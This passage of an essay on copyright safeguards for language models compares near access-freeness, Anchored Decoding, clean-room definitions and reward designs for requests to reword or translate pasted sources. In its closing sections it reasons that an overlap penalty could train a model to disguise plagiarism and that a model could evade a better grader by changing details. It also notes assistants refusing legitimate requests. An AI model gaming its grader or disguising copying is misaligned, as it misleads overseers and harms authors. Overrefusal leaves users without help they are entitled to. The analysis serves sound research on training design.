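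Vyas and colleagues also show how to build a model that meets the condition. The developer splits the training data in two, so that each protected work is in only one half, and trains a model on each half. The final model gives every output the lower of the two models' probabilities, scaled up so that the total is 1. Suppose the first model reproduces the Hanne story half the time, the second reproduces the Millbrook article half the time, and they otherwise write the same ordinary prose. Each copy has a probability of zero under one of the models, so the final model never produces either. It gives the ordinary prose twice the probability that each of the two models does, which puts it exactly one bit away from each.

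This construction fails if both halves of the training data contain copies of the story, because both models will reproduce it. It also has no effect on a story the user pastes in. Both models learn to translate, so to the extent that they agree on a translation, taking the lower of their two probabilities preserves it.

### Anchored Decoding

Training two large models is expensive. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) applies the same idea to an existing model as it generates text. It pairs a large "risky" model, trained on protected books, with a small "safe" one trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. For the main test, the researchers used Llama 3.1 70B as the risky model and trained a 1.8-billion-parameter model, TinyComma, as the safe one.

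Both models read the same prompt and assign a probability to every possible next token. The algorithm multiplies the two sets of probabilities, giving each model a weight, and rescales the result. It gives the risky model as much weight as it can without moving too far from the safe model. It measures this distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities.

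Suppose the text so far is "Each evening Hanne set the harbour" and only two words could follow. The risky model has memorised the story and gives "clock" a probability of 0.90, while the safe model gives it 0.01. Combining the models with equal weights gives "clock" a probability of 0.23. This uses 0.53 units of a budget, whereas following the risky model completely would use 3.8. When the probabilities of several words in a row are reduced like this, the memorised sentence becomes very unlikely.

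Each step adds a fixed amount to the budget, and any unused amount carries over. Ordinary prose uses little of the budget because the two models' predictions for it are mostly similar. Before it starts, the algorithm also subtracts a "prefix debt" from the budget. This is the risky model's average advantage on the five prompt tokens that it predicted much better than the safe model did. The debt matters because most copying begins in the first few words of the output.

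The algorithm guarantees that the finished text's average divergence from the safe model stays within the total budget. This is a weaker guarantee than the inequality above. Suppose the safe model would produce the Hanne story with probability 10⁻³⁰. A model that recited it one time in ten, and otherwise matched the safe model, would have an average divergence of only 9.5 bits, which is within an average limit of 10 bits. The algorithm won't necessarily copy that often, but the guarantee alone doesn't rule it out. The researchers also tried a version with a worst-case limit, which achieved a better trade-off between copying and fluency but was less accurate about facts.

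The main pair of models ran only about 1.1 times slower than Llama alone and did 2.6 per cent more arithmetic. The researchers measured copying on passages from 16 novels and looked for settings that closed at least 75 per cent of the gap in copying between the risky and safe models. At the best of these settings, 53 per cent of the factual claims in the system's biographies were accurate, against 9 per cent for the safe model alone. Its fluency score was 4.0 out of 5, against 3.0. The method needs access to the model's internal probabilities, which a developer has but an outside business using an API often lacks.

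The limit on supplied sources applies here too, because both models receive the pasted text as input. If the safe model can reword the text, the two models will largely agree and the algorithm will have little effect. If it can't, the result may be worse. For example, a small safe model that can't process Hungarian would worsen a translation from Hungarian, whether or not the user had the rights. The prefix debt could also penalise the wrong person. A learner who pastes the chorus of a famous song to have it explained would incur a debt, because the risky model has memorised many of its tokens, while someone rewording an obscure newspaper article for profit probably wouldn't. These effects follow from the formulas, but the main experiments did not test them.

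### Can copyright be reduced to privacy?

Near access-freeness borrows from privacy research, which aims to make a model's behaviour depend very little on any single item in its training data. Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues (2023) argue in *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* that this aim does not suit copyright. While a person's medical diagnosis should have no influence on what a model tells strangers, a book is supposed to influence later writers, who may use its facts, ideas and methods, quote a little of it, or parody it.

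The approach is therefore too strict in some cases. Suppose a model that never saw the Millbrook article would name Paul Reiner as the bridge's inspector one time in a million. With *k* at 10, the real model could name him at most about one time in a thousand, although his name is a fact that anyone may repeat. Vyas and colleagues point out that their definition lets a model use ideas and information from protected works, but the *k*-bit limit applies to those too.

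It is also too lenient in other cases, because a model can learn a work's expression from other works. Elkin-Koren and colleagues give the example of Warhol's portraits of Prince. A developer could leave out Goldsmith's photograph and still train on the portraits, which contain much of the photograph's expression. Vyas and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest removing whole clusters of related material, but that is hard to do for any story with translations, reviews and fan sites.

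One possible repair is to give the comparison model access to the protected work but train it to learn only lawful uses, such as parody. Elkin-Koren and colleagues show that this is difficult because the real model must stay close to all of the comparison models at once. If even one of them was trained without the Sergeant Plover strip, it will assign a very low probability to a parody of Plover, and the inequality will suppress the parody along with the copies.

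These researchers would rather use the methods to help courts measure qualities such as originality than to decide cases. In later work with Haviv, they proposed asking whether an output is substantially similar to protected expression, whether the similarity is literal, whether it persists across different prompts, and whether it would arise without access to the original. The last two questions are useful when the model has recalled the source, but only the first two are of much use when the user has pasted it in.

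### Blameless users

Cohen (2026), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, agrees that nobody can reduce copyright to a formula and says it is a straw man to suggest that anyone tried. A formula can still give conditions that are enough to prevent copying. Overly strict conditions can be improved later, but overly lenient ones are useless. This is a reasonable way to design a guarantee against infringement, but an assistant that is too strict will refuse requests it should fulfill.

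Cohen argues that near access-freeness is too lenient. The proof uses an unusual model that stores its training works and returns one whenever a prompt describes its unprotected ideas. Suppose only one half of the training data contains the Hanne story, and a user asks for a story about a sister who tampers with a clock. The model trained on that half returns the stored story with probability 1, and the other model produces it with probability 10⁻³⁰. The method takes the lower of the two probabilities for each output, which is 10⁻³⁰ for the story and zero for everything else. Rescaling then raises the story's probability to 1, so the final model outputs a text the user never requested, and the guarantee for that prompt loosens to about 100 bits.

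A second proof shows that even if *k* is tiny, each answer can leak a little of the training data, and a user can assemble the whole through repeated prompts. Claude's rule against supplying a song one line at a time addresses a practical version of this problem. Real models don't store works as neatly as Cohen's do, so the proofs show what the definition permits but provide little evidence of how often it happens.

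Cohen replaces the definition with one that depends on the user. It uses a hypothetical clean room, where the user works with a model trained without a particular protected work or anything derived from it. A user is blameless to degree β if their chance of producing something substantially similar to that work in the clean room is at most β. The training method gives protection at level κ if every user who is blameless to degree β has at most a κ chance of copying with the real model.

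Cohen proves that one kind of training provides this protection. It has to be differentially private, meaning that adding or removing one item changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small error δ. No protected work's expression may be in more than one training item. The protection then holds if

> κ ≥ (e^ε × *N* + 1) × β + *N* × δ

where *N* is the number of protected works whose expression is in the data. Take ε = 5, *N* = 200,000 and δ = 0, and suppose that someone writing a wedding toast will accept a one-in-ten risk of copying. By the formula, β must be about 3 in a billion. Cohen gives one in a million for this example, which seems to be an arithmetical slip. Cohen guesses that a careful person can reach somewhere between one in a million and one in a billion, so the guarantee would barely cover the toast. It is more realistic for fine-tuning on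 tens of thousands of items, as Cohen acknowledges, and nobody can check whether a particular user is blameless.

The definition handles a supplied source more sensibly than near access-freeness does. A user who pastes in the Hanne story and asks for new synonyms would get a near-equivalent in the clean room too, so their β is close to 1. The definition offers them no protection, because they caused the copying. But the student who pastes in the story to practise reading French also has a β close to 1. The definition is based only on similarity and ignores fair use, so it does not distinguish the student from a plagiarist.

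Cohen also proposes that the provider compensate the owner if the copied work appears too often in the training data, which lawyers could establish from the provider's records. This rule would have an odd result when users supply the source themselves, because the provider could have to pay when someone pastes in a very famous novel and sells the translation. Famous novels are the most likely to be duplicated in the training data. OpenAI's existing terms handle this better because they withhold protection from users who had no right to use what they put in.

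### What training for these requests would need

Most of the methods above don't account for why the user wants the text, although that is often the only difference between a lawful request and a harmful one. FUA-LLM is an exception because the lawyers judged its training answers under the fair use factors, the first of which includes purpose. In one printed example, a user wants the chorus of an Adele song for a personal letter. The answer mentions this purpose but still concludes that supplying the words would probably not be fair use. A developer could go further and train a model on requests where the purpose changes the answer. The design below is based on the cases and experiments so far and has not been tested.

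The training examples would need labels for who supplied the source, what the user means to do with the result, and how far the result could replace the original for people who don't already have it. Each request would also need wrong answers of both kinds, where both are possible:

| Request | Best answer | Too strict | Too close |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reader with dyslexia pastes in a page of *The Salt Ledger* and asks for plainer English | The whole page in plainer English | A three-line summary | None, since the reader needs all of it |
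| A user pastes in the Millbrook investigation and wants a version for a village newsletter | A short item with credit and a link | A refusal | A paraphrase that keeps the rust and the tricycle |
| A user uploads the whole of *The Salt Ledger* and wants a plainer edition to sell, without permission | Help with asking the publisher for a licence | Refusing to discuss the book | The complete edition |

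For reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores, a grader could use a simple formula:

> reward = usefulness − *w* × substitution

Both quantities run from 0 to 1, and *w* depends on the purpose. It might be 1 for unlicensed publication and 0 for a reader's own study. For the newsletter, a refusal gets a reward of 0. A close paraphrase might score 0.9 for both usefulness and substitution, so its reward would also be 0. The short credited item might score 0.7 and 0.1, for a reward of 0.6. If refusal and full compliance were the only options, they would tie, and small grading errors would determine which one the model learned. Allowing partial help gives the model an option with a higher reward to learn. For the reader with dyslexia, *w* is 0, so the full page gets a reward of 1 and a refusal still gets 0.

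Sen Sharma and colleagues' combined score would rank the three newsletter answers in much the same way. But it has no term for purpose, so the plainer page would score lower unless the program that estimates infringement risk were given information about who the page was for.

Most real users don't state a purpose, so the training set needs many requests without one, and the best response to most of these is to help. As in testing, some of the stated purposes should be plainly false, or the model will learn to comply with any request that includes "it's for my own study." If the training data consists entirely of risky requests, the model will learn to treat every request as risky. Sen Sharma and colleagues reduce this effect by routing only flagged prompts to a cautious model, but their router flags protected works, which include nearly every pasted lyric or article.

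Good labels would be expensive but feasible. If ten lawyers split 9,000 pairs and spent five minutes on each pair, they would finish in about two working weeks.

### Why a penalty on shared words would backfire

A faster option is to subtract points for every word that the output shares with the source, which software can count instantly. This penalty might well reduce recitation, but for requests to reword a text, it would probably teach the model to disguise copying better. This is also inference, because none of the studies above trains a model with such a penalty.

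Consider the first sentence of the Hanne story. The version with swapped synonyms had a ROUGE-L score of 0.60. A model that loses points for overlap could write this instead:

> Her brother never caught his boat, because by dusk Hanne had nudged a quayside dial eleven minutes ahead.

The score is now 0.15, about the same as for the French translation, but the story still has the sister, the doctored clock, the eleven minutes and the missed boat. The user asked for the same story in other words, so the model gets full marks for usefulness if it keeps the content, and it loses fewer points if the new wording obscures the source. Training would therefore push it towards the output a plagiarist wants, which is also the kind an author would find hardest to detect.

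Some related evidence comes from MemFree, a filter that works while the model writes, without any training, and stops it from completing any run of words that occurs in a protected text. When Liu and colleagues used it on Llama 3 and asked for the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the model kept the address, the drill company and the husband's moustache, but changed words around them and invented a good deal. Across the 50 protected books, the filter cut the longest copied run from 7.8 to 3.3 words but did not make the model more likely to decline. The Harry Potter example does not prove that training would have the same effect, but it shows how a rule against matching words can leave the content in place.

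The penalty would also punish legitimate copying. A student who asks for help with the commas in their own essay wants nearly every word kept. A reviewer needs to quote the book accurately, and a programmer who adapts MIT-licensed code has to keep the notice unchanged.

A better grader would penalise the author's distinctive choices when they remain in an output that could replace the original, and ignore them when the purpose is private reading or criticism. A model could learn to evade that grader too, perhaps by changing a detail, such as setting Hanne's clock twelve minutes fast. Developers would still need people to compare a sample of outputs with their sources and add the evasions they find to the next round of training.
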